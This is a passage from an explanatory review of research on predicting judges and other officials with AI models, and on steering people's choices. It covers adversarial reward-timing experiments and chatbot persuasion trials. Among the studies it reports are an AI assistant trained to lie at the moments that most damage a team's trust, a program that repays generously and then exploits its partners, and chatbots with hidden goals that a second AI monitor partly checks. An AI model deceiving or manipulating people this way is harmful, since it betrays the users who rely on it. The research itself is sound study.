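Stiglitz fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, the model on which Centaur was built, to predict each justice's vote. The training data covered the 2010 to 2023 terms and included lower-court decisions, briefs and oral argument transcripts. On the 2024 term, the model predicted 74% of votes correctly, compared with 65% for always guessing "reverse". It predicted the outcome correctly in 46 of 56 cases (82%), five more than the same rule would have. It correctly predicted 39 of the 41 reversals but only 7 of the 15 affirmances.

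Human forecasters predicted votes more accurately than the model but outcomes less accurately. Players of FantasySCOTUS, an online prediction league, correctly predicted about 80% of the votes and 76% of the outcomes in the same term. They could read commentary and wait until just before each ruling to predict, while the model's predictions were fixed when the oral argument ended.

The model's gain varied widely between justices. The figures in the right-hand column below are approximate, calculated from the error rates that Stiglitz reports.

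| Justice | Model's accuracy on votes | Always guessing "reverse" |
|---|---|---|
| Sotomayor | 86% | 69% |
| Jackson | 86% | 73% |
| Roberts | 77% | 74% |
| Kavanaugh | 74% | 75% |
| Kagan | 71% | 65% |
| Barrett | 70% | 66% |
| Gorsuch | 70% | 55% |
| Thomas | 70% | 59% |
| Alito | 67% | 56% |

Each justice cast only about 56 votes, so a gap of 3 or 4 points is two votes. Even so, the pattern makes such a model less useful for winning cases. The gains were large for Sotomayor and Jackson, the two most liberal justices, who are often in the minority, but small or absent for Roberts, Kavanaugh and Barrett. A litigant would particularly want to know Kavanaugh's vote in advance, because he has been in the majority more often than any other justice since at least 1953, according to the Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court*.

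*Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) reports a related weakness in general-purpose chatbots. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were asked to forecast every case argued in the 2025 term. Much of their success with individual justices came from the court's usual ideological line-up and had little to do with the particular case. They also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the court resolved on narrow technical grounds. The Next Big Idea Club article describes the same error in the previous term, when a popular model given the briefs predicted that 21% of rulings would be unanimous, but 42% were.

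Newer models may do better than these four. Josh Blackman, one of Katz's co-authors, wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that AI had "completely obliterated" their earlier work and that an AI agent's forecast would now be far more accurate than their algorithm's. This is an expert's impression, not a test result. The old algorithm is also a weak baseline, since it did no better on recent outcomes than always guessing "reverse".

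### Answers the model already had

A forecast must use only what was known before the decision, and many studies of courts break this rule. Some of the best-known work concerns the European Court of Human Rights. *DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) describes a model by Medvedeva and colleagues that read the court's judgments and identified, with an average accuracy of 75%, which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the court had found violated.

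A judgment is a poor basis for a forecast, even with the verdict deleted, because the court writes its account of the facts when it already knows, or nearly knows, how the case will end. A judge who has decided that police mistreated a prisoner is likely to describe the injuries at length, while one who has decided otherwise may give more space to gaps in the medical evidence. A model can score well by learning these differences, but a lawyer with a pending case has no such text to give it. Medvedeva later criticised the field for calling this kind of exercise prediction. A real forecast would have to use documents that exist before the judgment, such as the application and the government's reply.

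Language models add another problem, because they may have read about the ruling during training. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave ten recent models the facts and central yes-or-no question of 110 divided Supreme Court cases, all decided by June 2025. With no information about any justice, the models matched the court's ruling 91% of the time. Always giving the more common answer would have matched it 57% of the time, and no forecaster has come near 91% on live cases. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly recalling the rulings.

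The simplest safeguard is to test a model on rulings issued after its training ended. The four chatbots in Stillwell and Harrington's study were released before the court decided the cases they were tested on. Stiglitz's study is a little less secure. Meta released Llama 3.1 before the 2024 term began, but Stiglitz used other, unnamed frontier models to extract the legal issues from the briefs. If any of those models had been trained on text about the rulings, its summaries could have contained hints of the result.

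### What knowing the judge adds

The relevant figure for anyone who wants to steer an official is how much a forecast improves when the model is given the official's identity. Overall accuracy combines this improvement with everything the model can predict from the case itself.

To measure the gain directly, Zheng and colleagues had language models read each justice's earlier opinions and answer fourteen questions about each one, such as whether it followed the text of a law or its purpose, and whether it deferred to the government. An answer scored −1 for one side, +1 for the other and 0 if the opinion was unclear, and the researchers averaged each justice's nonzero scores on each question. A justice who had followed the text in 15 opinions and the purpose in 5 would score (−15 + 5) ÷ 20 = −0.5 on that question. The models then received this profile of averages, without the justice's name,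 and predicted the justice's answer in a new case.

Each of the 110 cases appeared twice, once for the author of the court's opinion and once for the author of the dissent. A model without a profile receives the same information both times, so it is right about one author and wrong about the other, for an accuracy of exactly 50%. The profiles raised average accuracy to 61.7%. The best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 71.2%, and the weakest, GPT-5.6 Luna, reached 51.5%.

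The gain did not come only from telling liberals from conservatives. One of the fourteen questions concerned political outlook, and without it the average gain fell only from 11.9 points to 10.1, using profiles that gave recent opinions more weight. (Some of the other questions overlap with politics, so this doesn't remove ideology altogether.)

The models' memory of the rulings makes the size of the gain uncertain. Even with the profile, they were correct for 83% of the majority authors but only 41% of the dissenters, which suggests that they often kept repeating the answer they remembered. They might use the profile better on cases they had never seen, but they might also have recognised a justice from the profile and recalled how that justice voted, which would exaggerate the gain. The study also covers only cases in which the justices disagreed. In unanimous cases, about two in five of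 the total, the justice's identity makes no difference to the answer.

*The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) looked for the same effect in 18,937 French appeal court rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. French law gives judges wide discretion in these cases. Zambrano trained some models on a single judge's past rulings and one general model on the rulings of many judges. The best single-judge models reached an F1 score of 92.85%, compared with 82.63% for the general model, although it had 20 to 100 times as much data. For comparison, 67% of the rulings favoured the mother.

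The difference of 10 points probably overstates what knowing the judge adds, because it compares the best of many models with a single model. Suppose 40 single-judge models each have a true accuracy of 83% and are tested on 25 rulings. The chance that at least one of them gets 24 or more right is about 90%. A single-judge model could also score high easily if its judge nearly always ruled for the mother. Zambrano reports that single-judge models consistently beat the general one and didn't transfer well to other judges, which is better evidence that judges differ. But the facts used by the models came from the published rulings, which is the same fault as in the European Court studies. If a judge describes fathers in a certain way before ruling against them, a single-judge model can learn that habit of writing.

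Both studies suggest that knowing the judge's identity improves predictions by something like 10 points when the law leaves room for disagreement. That would help a litigant who can choose between judges. The profiles in Zheng's study may also help with persuasion because, unlike a simple forecast of "reverse", they describe the kinds of argument a justice has accepted. Zheng and colleagues modelled the profiles on how lawyers already read a judge's past opinions before a hearing. They did not test whether a brief written to fit the profile would change a vote.

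Most judges are harder to profile than Supreme Court justices. Lower-court judges often have much less extensive public records, according to the National Law Review. Stiglitz explains that courts can also limit the data by issuing unsigned opinions or withholding dissents, as the European Court of Justice does. France has banned the profiling of named judges. The federal appeals court in Washington, by contrast, began announcing earlier which judges would hear a case, partly because some parties might then settle.

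### Central bankers, legislators and enforcement staff

In a simulation of a central bank's interest-rate committee, each language model plays one member. It receives that member's speeches and past votes along with the latest economic figures, and the models then debate and vote. Matching the real decision is weak evidence that the simulation reproduces how the members decide, because central banks usually signal their intentions and investors bet on the result. To provide stronger evidence, the simulation would have to predict decisions more accurately than market prices do just before the meeting.

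Accuracy in predicting individual votes is no easier to interpret, because central bankers seldom dissent. If a committee of 12 has one dissent at every second meeting, predicting that everyone votes with the chair is right 23 times in 24, or 96%. A simulation should therefore be tested on whether it identifies the dissenter. Past meetings can't provide that test if the models were trained on the minutes, and the Federal Reserve's committee holds only eight scheduled meetings a year, so building a fair record from new meetings takes a long time.

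A researcher can also add political pressure to a simulated meeting and see whether the votes change, but this shows how language models respond to a description of pressure. Nobody can check the result by rerunning the real meeting without the pressure. The simulated members may also be too alike, since the digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested varied less than the people they imitated.

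Models of legislators usually place each member on a left-right scale according to past recorded votes, known as roll calls. A standard version is

P(yes) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ax − b))

where x is the member's position, a is how sharply the bill divides left from right, and b is how hard the bill is to support. For a bill with a = 2 and b = 0, a member at +1 votes yes with probability 88% and a member at −1 with probability 12%. A member at 0 has a probability of 50%, so the model says least about the moderates whom a lobbyist would most want to understand.

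The values of a and b come from the votes on the bill, so a model fitted after the vote may classify nearly every legislator correctly without having forecast anything, much like the Supreme Court method that needed the other eight votes. To forecast the vote, a model has to estimate a and b beforehand from the bill's text, sponsors and subject.

The baseline is also high, because party membership predicts most votes in many legislatures. Suppose the governing party holds 52 of 100 seats, and three of its members join the opposition to defeat a bill by 51 votes to 49. Predicting that every member votes with their party would be correct for 97 members but would get the result wrong. An AI model that could identify those three members would be valuable to a lobbyist, but its overall accuracy would hardly show whether it could do so.

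Regulators' enforcement decisions pose a different problem, because the public sees mainly the cases an agency brings. Suppose 200 of 1,000 firms break a rule and the agency acts against 20 of them. Guessing "no action" for every firm would be right 98% of the time. A model trained on the 20 cases can learn what they have in common, but it can't learn why the agency left the other 180 firms alone unless somebody knows who they are. The agency may have missed those breaches, judged them minor or run out of staff. The reason matters to a firm that hopes to escape notice, but an accuracy figure based on published cases doesn't reveal it. A good test would need the agency's files on dropped complaints and inspections that found nothing.

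### Whether the predictable cases are worth influencing

Stiglitz's model gave fairly reliable probabilities, and it was always right in the cases where it was at least 75% confident. A party gains little by trying to influence a result that is nearly settled. If a better brief doubles the odds of winning, it raises a 50% chance to 67%, but a 90% chance only to 95%.

In most Supreme Court cases, the model's predicted chance of reversal was a little above 50%. Few cases had a side that was certain to lose, as one would expect if parties settle hopeless cases. A company with many cases could use a reliable forecast to identify which were close enough to justify spending more money on them.

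But the forecast may come too late. When Stiglitz retrained the model without the transcripts of oral arguments, its accuracy fell from 74% to 70% on votes and from 82% to 71% on outcomes, slightly below the 73% from always guessing "reverse". Its accuracy on Gorsuch's votes fell to about 55%, no better than the same rule. The parties file their main briefs before oral argument, so the model became useful only after they had made most of their case. They could still settle, and an investor could still trade on the forecast, but neither would influence the justices.

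Important cases are sometimes easier to predict. The court tends to release its most controversial rulings in June, and the model predicted 90% of the June rulings correctly, compared with about two-thirds of those from March to May. It was also right in eight of the nine cases decided 6–3, many of which followed the usual ideological divide, but in only six of the ten decided 7–2. FantasySCOTUS players were right in eight of the nine and five of the ten.

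Litigants have much to gain from winning the June cases, but the stable positions that make the justices predictable also make them hard to persuade. The forecast is more useful to groups deciding which disputes to bring to the court, and to presidents and senators deciding who should sit on it.

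## Experiments that use a model of the person to steer choices

The forecasters described so far did not try to change behaviour, but a smaller group of experiments has used models of human decision-making to influence real choices. In the simplest, participants chose between two equally good options and, about 70% of the time, picked the one the experimenters favoured. But the experimenters controlled every reward the participants received, and designers who relied on intuition did about as well as those who used mathematical models.

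### A program that decides where the rewards go

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) describes a game in which a player chooses between two squares on a screen 100 times. After each choice, the player sees a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face, worth nothing. Before each choice, a program called the adversary places a reward behind the left square, the right square, both or neither. The program is designed to make the player choose one of the squares, the target, as often as possible.

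The adversary must put exactly 25 rewards behind each square over the course of the game, because if it could reward only the target, it would hardly need a model of the player. The two squares are therefore worth the same, and the adversary can favour the target only through the timing of the rewards.

The researchers built the adversary in two steps and then tried it on people.

1. They trained a small neural network, the learner model, on the games of 484 people who had played without an adversary. The network takes in a player's picks and rewards so far and gives a probability for the next pick.
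2. They trained the adversary by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out actions and comes to favour those that score well. It scored whenever the learner model picked the target. This training took so many games that using real people would have been impractical.
3. They set the adversary against 157 new people recruited online. The learner model followed each person's picks, and the adversary used its updated state to place the next rewards.

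These people picked the target 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the simulated player. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest the gap may reflect differences between the people they tested and those in the training data. If people would otherwise have chosen the two squares equally often, the effect is 20 percentage points. That assumption is reasonable because the squares were equally rewarded, but the experiment had no control group to confirm it.

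### Why timing is enough

The adversary usually began by rewarding the target several times in a row. Once the player was choosing the target consistently, the adversary assigned the other square's rewards to turns when the player was unlikely to pick that square, and rewarded the target only occasionally to save some rewards for later. If the player switched to the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. Some simulated players tended to try the other square once and go straight back, so the adversary put a reward behind that square just after they had left it.

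Suppose a player picks the target 90% of the time in half of the trials and 50% of the time in the other half, or 70% overall. If the rewards fall at random, over 100 trials the player gets an average of 17.5 rewards from 70 picks of the target and 7.5 from 30 picks of the other square. Each square gives a reward on a quarter of its picks, so the player has no reason to prefer either.

An adversary that can tell the two kinds of trial apart can put all 50 rewards in the trials where the player favours the target.

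| | Rewards found on the target | Rewards found on the other square | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards placed at random | 17.5 in 70 picks (25%) | 7.5 in 30 picks (25%) | 25 |
| Rewards placed by the adversary | 22.5 in 70 picks (32%) | 2.5 in 30 picks (8%) | 25 |

The target now seems four times as good as the other square. The player's total is the same as before, so a disappointing score won't reveal the adversary. The adversary only has to recognise when the player has settled on the target, not predict every pick correctly.

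The adversary, like the prosecutor in *Bayesian Persuasion*, never reports a false result. But the method counts as manipulation because these players, unlike the judge in that model, did not know that someone was choosing what they saw.

The model has to be roughly right about how the player learns. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard formula in which a player keeps a running estimate of each option's reward and usually picks the option with the higher estimate. This adversary raised the target's share to 73.4% against simulated Q-learners, but only to 58.1% against the learner model trained on people. The adversary designed for people reached 55.2% against Q-learners.

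An adversary can also lead players into sequences of rewards that never occurred in the training data, where the learner model's forecasts may be poor. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their network small partly for this reason. A more general model of choice, such as Centaur, might predict choices in these sequences better, but its failures on altered experiments suggest that generality alone wouldn't solve the problem.

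### Causing mistakes and exploiting trust

Another experiment tested attention. Players saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for the common kind, which made up 90%, but not for the rare kind. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it received no information about how the player was doing. The 139 players who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

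The adversary had a small effect, causing two extra errors in 350 trials. It placed more of the rare shapes late in the game, when people were more likely to make mistakes, but kept them far enough apart that players didn't become alert. This didn't require predicting each player individually, just as a lawyer could save a misleading brief for late afternoon, when most judges are tired, without predicting how a particular judge would behave.

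The third experiment used a trust game. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could invest any part of it with the program. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the program then chose how much to give back. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one version to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' total earnings equal.

The profit-seeking version repaid generously at first, cut repayments sharply once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more from its 209 human partners than a program that repaid at random. The fair version, tested on 155 people, left a smaller gap between the two players' earnings than either of the other programs. For example, if someone invested 10 of their 20 units, it returned about 30% of the tripled sum, which left both players with about 20 units.

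Researchers at Google DeepMind have used similar methods to help groups cooperate. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), groups of four received money from a shared pool and decided how much to put back, and whatever they returned grew by 40%. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate human players, then used these imitations to train a program to divide the pool. Real groups took home more in total when the program managed the pool than under any of three fixed rules. The program shut out players who gave nothing back, but usually only for a few rounds, and then offered them a generous share to bring them back in.

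The researchers then wrote a simple rule that copied the main part of the program's strategy, which was to share more equally when the pool was full. The rule produced about as much money as the original program in one experiment and slightly less than an improved version in another. The players also liked the rule better. Once the program had found a good strategy, anyone could have applied most of it without a model of the players.

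McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, left the rewards unchanged and had a trained program recommend which group members should be connected. These groups finished with a cooperation rate of 77.7%, compared with 42.8% in groups whose connections never changed. A court official who decides which judges sit together has some of this power to choose connections, but the parties to a case do not.

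### A competition between models and intuition

The two-square game came from a contest that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. They wanted to know whether mathematical models of choice could steer people better than the rules of thumb behind most nudges. Researchers could submit a static schedule, which fixed the place of every reward in advance, or a dynamic one, which responded to each player's choices. A designer with a good model can search among the roughly 6 × 10⁴⁶ static schedules that satisfy the rule of 25 rewards per option.

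Before the contest, Dan and Loewenstein tried several schedules on simulated players that followed the Q-learning formula. Some were based on Q-learning, and others on a different model called CATIE.

| Basis of the schedule | Target chosen, static | Target chosen, dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (the right model) | 64% | 70% |
| CATIE (the wrong model) | 53% | 52% |
| Rule of thumb: target rewards first, the others last | 55% | |

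Even a schedule that responded to every choice did worse than the rule of thumb when it used the wrong model. For real people, though, CATIE (contingent average, trend, inertia and exploration) was the better model. It combines tendencies such as repeating one's last choice and occasionally trying the alternative.

Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein published the results in 2025. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) reports that more than 3,000 people took part and that the CATIE schedule significantly outperformed schedules based on Q-learning or on intuition alone. This ranking must refer to the static schedules, because a dynamic entry called RaCaS beat every other schedule, static or dynamic.

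CATIE's lead over the best intuitive schedule was small, perhaps only about one percentage point. *Behind RaCaS*, a post by one of that program's designers, reports that the team's best static entry drew about 64% of choices to the target and did not differ significantly from the winner. That entry put the target's rewards early and placed many of the non-target rewards just after a target reward, when players seldom switch. Comparisons in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) imply that the winning static schedule scored about 65%.

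RaCaS, which stands for "regularity as carrot and stick", also began with intuition. When its designers tried out their static schedules on colleagues, people kept saying they had worked out the logic, so the designers gave players a pattern to find. At first, every second pick of the target earned a reward, then every third, and later every fourth and fifth. A player who tried the other option interrupted the pattern and had to commit to the target again to restore it. The program hid the other option's rewards by placing them on turns when picking the target would also earn one, and left any surplus for the end.

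Players chose the target 69.8% of the time. In two slightly different versions, they chose it 70.4% and 69.2% of the time, so the result was probably not a fluke. On average, players won no more than they would have by picking at random. Players who split their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards, while the rest found 24.6, so following the pattern cost people about three cents.

RaCaS and the neural network of Dezfouli and colleagues were almost equally effective, although RaCaS used no fitted model of anybody and relied on the rough prediction that people who think they have found a pattern will stick with it. The static schedules needed even less information, because they treated every player the same. RaCaS beat an even split by 20 points. Someone with control of the rewards and good intuition could get about 14 of those points, and responding to each player's choices added about six.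 In the prosecutor example, too, most of the gain came from control over the evidence, and much less came from knowledge of the judge.

Effects are usually far smaller when designers control less of the setting. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report a Cohen's d of 1.16 for RaCaS and cite a review of nudges that found an average of 0.04 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish successes. The two figures come from very different kinds of study, so their ratio means little, but they give reason not to expect a 20-point effect outside the laboratory.

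### Steering AI systems and the people who rely on them

*Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the two-square experiment with language models as the players. Each model played a space explorer choosing between two planets, and an adversary trained on its earlier games placed the gold.

| Player | Target chosen without an adversary | With an adversary |
|---|---|---|
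| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% |

Three of the four models were much easier to steer than people, because they tended to settle on one planet after an early reward and stay there even when it stopped giving rewards. All four models are old, and newer ones may explore more. Still, an official who hands a repeated decision to an AI agent may be replacing a decision-maker who is fairly hard to steer with one that is easy to steer.

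An AI adviser can also steer people's choices. In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), 25 teams of three students answered 25 rounds of trivia questions with help from an AI assistant. After discussing each question, the students divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whose answer they trusted, and the team scored the points given to whoever was right. The assistant was 75% accurate for the first ten rounds. After that, it worked against the team, using a model of how the students' trust changed to choose when a wrong answer would do the most damage.

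The assistant lied by agreeing with the team's most accurate member on questions that person had got wrong. This reduced the teams' scores, and a neural network trained on other teams' behaviour lowered them more than a simpler psychological model of trust did. The students gave the assistant's answers fewer points as it made more errors, which they could do because they learned the right answer after every round. A commission that takes bad advice about a merger may not find out for years, or at all.

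### How a judge's position differs from a player's

In the two-square game, the experimenter controlled every reward. Players chose between the same two squares 100 times, saw the result of each choice immediately, played for a cent at a time and did not know that an adversary existed. Most of these conditions do not apply to judges and regulators.

A party to a lawsuit controls almost nothing that might reward a judge. Approval from colleagues, a manageable workload and having rulings upheld on appeal all depend on other people. A government that decides judges' promotions has more control. Regulators are more exposed than judges because a company they supervise can choose when to cooperate, complain or sue. The trust game is the closest parallel because the program controlled only its own repayments. A company could likewise behave well in small matters for years and then exploit the regulator's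 trust in a large one.

The adversary needs repeated decisions to have enough training data and time to act. Bail hearings and routine licence renewals come up often enough, but a contested merger or a constitutional case may come up only once. The learner model had both the choices and the rewards of 484 people playing the same game, but even for routine decisions, court records contain the rulings without the praise, criticism or extra work that followed them.

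Feedback for officials is slow. An appeal court may take a year to reverse a ruling, and most rulings are never appealed, so a judge has few occasions to learn a habit from the results. The delay also hinders an adversary trying to steer them. RaCaS could respond to a player's change of mind on the next pick, while a company may need months to discover that a commissioner has begun to doubt it.

The small stakes gave players little reason to look hard for the hidden rewards. Judges have reputations to protect and usually have to publish their reasons, which forces them to make at least some effort to find evidence on the other side. None of the steering experiments tested whether larger rewards would have made players more careful, so it is unknown how much these pressures protect judges from being steered. The protection is probably weakest for officials who make hundreds of minor decisions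 a week and explain few of them.

Judges also know that both sides are trying to influence them, and suspicion can make people much harder to steer. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), private warnings from a second AI cut the success rate of a chatbot with a hidden goal from 65.4% to 30.4%. But openness doesn't always weaken steering. In later experiments by Koster and colleagues, players knew that the program was trying to maximise everyone's earnings, yet it still beat a fixed rule, and its advantage grew over three games in a row. Those players had good reason to cooperate, whereas a judge who learned that a company was timing its evidence would have reason to resist.

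The maker of an AI research tool used by judges would be closer to the experimenters' position than any litigant. It would choose which precedents judges see first, learn at once which suggestions each judge accepts, and have thousands of chances to adjust them. It could also earn trust by being right in easy cases, as the profit-seeking program did with its early repayments. But it would steer what the judge reads, so the opposing lawyer or a clerk who checks the precedents could still catch a slanted suggestion before it affected the ruling.

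## Experiments in which AI persuades people in conversation

Talking with a chatbot for about ten minutes shifts people's political opinions by roughly ten points on a 100-point scale. In two trials it also raised the share of people who signed a real petition, by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. Researchers have found little sign that these effects depend on predicting the individual. Data about the person added less than half a point to the shift in opinion. Chatbots changed opinions mainly by supplying many factual claims, some of them false.

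### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, collected 76,977 responses from adults in the UK. Each participant rated a statement about one of 707 political issues from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. The effect of a conversation is the average final rating minus the average in a control group that nobody tried to persuade. An effect of ten points means that the average rating was, say, 60 instead of 50, not that one person in ten changed sides.

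The average effect was 9.4 points, and some changes to the models increased it much more than others.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Choosing each reply by its predicted effect (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| Choosing each reply by its predicted effect (leading commercial models) | 0.6 |
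| Data about the person | 0.4 |

Telling models to use facts made them 27% more persuasive than a prompt that only told them to be as persuasive as they could. Models did worse than with the simple prompt when told to use moral reframing, which puts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, or deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences before making a case. Both techniques rely more on understanding the listener.

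Extra training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. The most successful method used a second model to predict, from the conversation so far, how much a reply would change the person's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's mind most. This raised a small open-source model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with that of a much larger commercial model. Prediction thus helped to steer people, but it needed only the conversation itself, not a file on each person.

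Hackenburg and colleagues also tried three ways of using such a file. The simplest gave the chatbot the person's first rating and their written explanation of it. The others added nine facts, such as age and political party, and trained the models on such data. None raised the effect by more than a point. The average gain was 0.43 points, about a twentieth of the effect of a typical conversation.

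That figure measures the value of knowing something about people in advance. It leaves out the value of what a chatbot learns during the conversation, since even the generic versions could read and respond to people's replies. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Adapting to the person may explain some of that difference, but a conversation can also include more information.

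The amount of information predicted persuasion better than anything about the listener. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. Claims became less accurate as their number grew. When told to use facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right, compared with 78% under other prompts. The errors probably didn't add to the persuasion, because telling a model to make things up produced more false claims without making it more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, training, prompt and personal data would move people by 15.9 points, and people who disagreed at the start by 26.5. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

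### Why studies of personalisation disagree

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reached a much more favourable conclusion about personal data. The researchers had ChatGPT and an earlier model, GPT-3, write short advertisements and appeals for particular kinds of people, such as an iPhone advert for extraverts. Across seven small studies with 1,788 participants, messages that matched the reader's personality, values or politics had a significant advantage in 20 of 33 tests.

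Much of the conflict comes from what each study compared. Suppose two messages are equally good on average, but the first moves half the population by 12 points and the other half by 8, while the second does the reverse. Sending either one to everybody has an average effect of 10. Sending each person the right message has an effect of 12, and sending each person the wrong one has an effect of 8. A study that compares right with wrong will find a difference of 4 points, and a study that compares right with generic will find 2. A real sender also has to predict which message suits whom. If the predictions are right 60% of the time, the average effect is

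0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 8 = 10.4

so personalisation gains only 0.4 points.

Most of the tests by Matz and colleagues compared messages written for different kinds of people, and they acknowledge that they can't tell whether matched messages attracted readers or mismatched ones put them off. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), which tested appeals for donations, suggests that both happen. Messages tailored to the wrong sort of person consistently did worse than generic ones, while correctly tailored messages raised more money than generic ones in only one of two studies.

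Matz and colleagues compared personalised with generic adverts in their last study, of 297 people whose personalities they had already measured. An advert for a weekend in Rome scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when ChatGPT had tailored it to the reader's personality, and readers said they would pay $117 more for the trip. The differences for Nike trainers were not significant.

The studies also measured different things. Matz and colleagues mostly asked participants whether an advert was persuasive, and a reader can admire an advert without wanting the product. When each participant saw only one version, matching raised these ratings but had no significant effect on what people said they would pay. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, by Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), likewise found that people rated political adverts as more persuasive when they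 suited their personality. Hackenburg and colleagues instead measured opinions on the issue before and after a conversation. The choice of appeal matters more in a short advert, which has room for only one, than in a nine-minute conversation, where a chatbot can try several.

A well-known debate experiment seemed to show that personal data helps AI persuade people in conversation too. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people argue an assigned side of a question, such as whether pupils should wear uniforms, against GPT-4 or another person. Half of the opponents received six facts about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation. Excluding ties, GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive than a human without them in 64% of comparisons. The original article also reported that GPT-4 was significantly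 more persuasive with the facts than without them.

That second result came from a calculation error, which Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues corrected in September 2026 (*Author Correction*). On the corrected figures, the facts raised the odds of greater agreement by 49%, with a margin of error from −3% to +128%. Converted in the same way as the 64%, personalised GPT-4 did better than the generic version about 60% of the time, though the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 69%. With 150 debates in each group, the experiment is too small to show whether personalisation is worthless or powerful. The much larger British trial can show this, at least for the kinds of personal data it used.

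*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, argues that it is more useful to ask which kinds of personalisation work, and by how much, than whether personalisation works at all, because it can only add to a persuader's options. People's past reactions to similar messages may be one of the more useful kinds of data. Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, gave language models the profiles of 301 young smokers and seven of each person's ratings of messages about quitting. The best of these digital twins predicted the person's exact rating of a new message, on a five-point scale, 45% to 49% of the time. Methods that did not use the earlier ratings were right at most 39% of the time. The study did not test whether the highest-rated messages made anyone smoke less.

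Judges' published opinions resemble those past ratings more than they resemble a personality profile, because they record which arguments a judge has accepted. The nearest equivalent in the conversation trials is participants' written explanations of their own views, which added less than a point. But a few sentences from a member of the public contain far less information than a judge's career of opinions, and no one has run the same comparison with legal briefs and judges.

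### Changing opinions and changing behaviour

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did as well as what they thought. In two trials with 17,950 responses from British adults, a chatbot tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition on a subject such as child poverty, facial recognition or the treatment of pigs. To sign, they had to go to a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. A control group chatted about something neutral, such as recycling.

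The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first trial. They raised it by 19.7 points in the second, which used newer models and prompts designed to produce action. Both figures are increases in the share of people who signed, whereas the trial of 707 issues used points on a rating scale. Participants in the first trial also gave the organisation an average of 8p more from their bonus.

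The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first trial, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. These correlations are imprecise because each rests on so few data points. By a standard calculation, the true value could be as high as 0.55 in the first trial and higher still in the second. The results for the prompt that told the chatbot to use facts about the issue are better evidence. In the second trial, this prompt was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at producing signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 for helping people to plan when and how they would act.

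Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. A campaign could therefore benefit from predicting who agrees with it, even if the prediction didn't help it decide what to say. Hackenburg and colleagues did not report a comparison between personalised and generic conversations. The closest test was a prompt that let the chatbot choose among all the strategies during the conversation. It raised signing by 23.7 points, 2.5 more than the best single strategy, so adapting to the person seems to have helped only a little.

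The gap between holding an opinion and acting on it matters more for regulators than for judges. A commissioner may believe for years that an industry's behaviour is harmful without opening an investigation, and a persuader could try to turn that belief into action. A judge has to decide the cases that arrive, so someone who wants a different ruling usually has to change the judge's view of the case. Winning the judge's goodwill may not be enough. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which changing a chatbot's personality and emotional language made people trust it more, or feel more empathy, without consistently changing how much they gave to charity.

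The largest effect on behaviour came from a shopping experiment. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book to receive after the study. They marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored and promoted those books in different ways. They then asked participants if they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books it favoured. The right-hand column gives the average share of correct answers, counting people who noticed no bias as zero.

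| How participants chose | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
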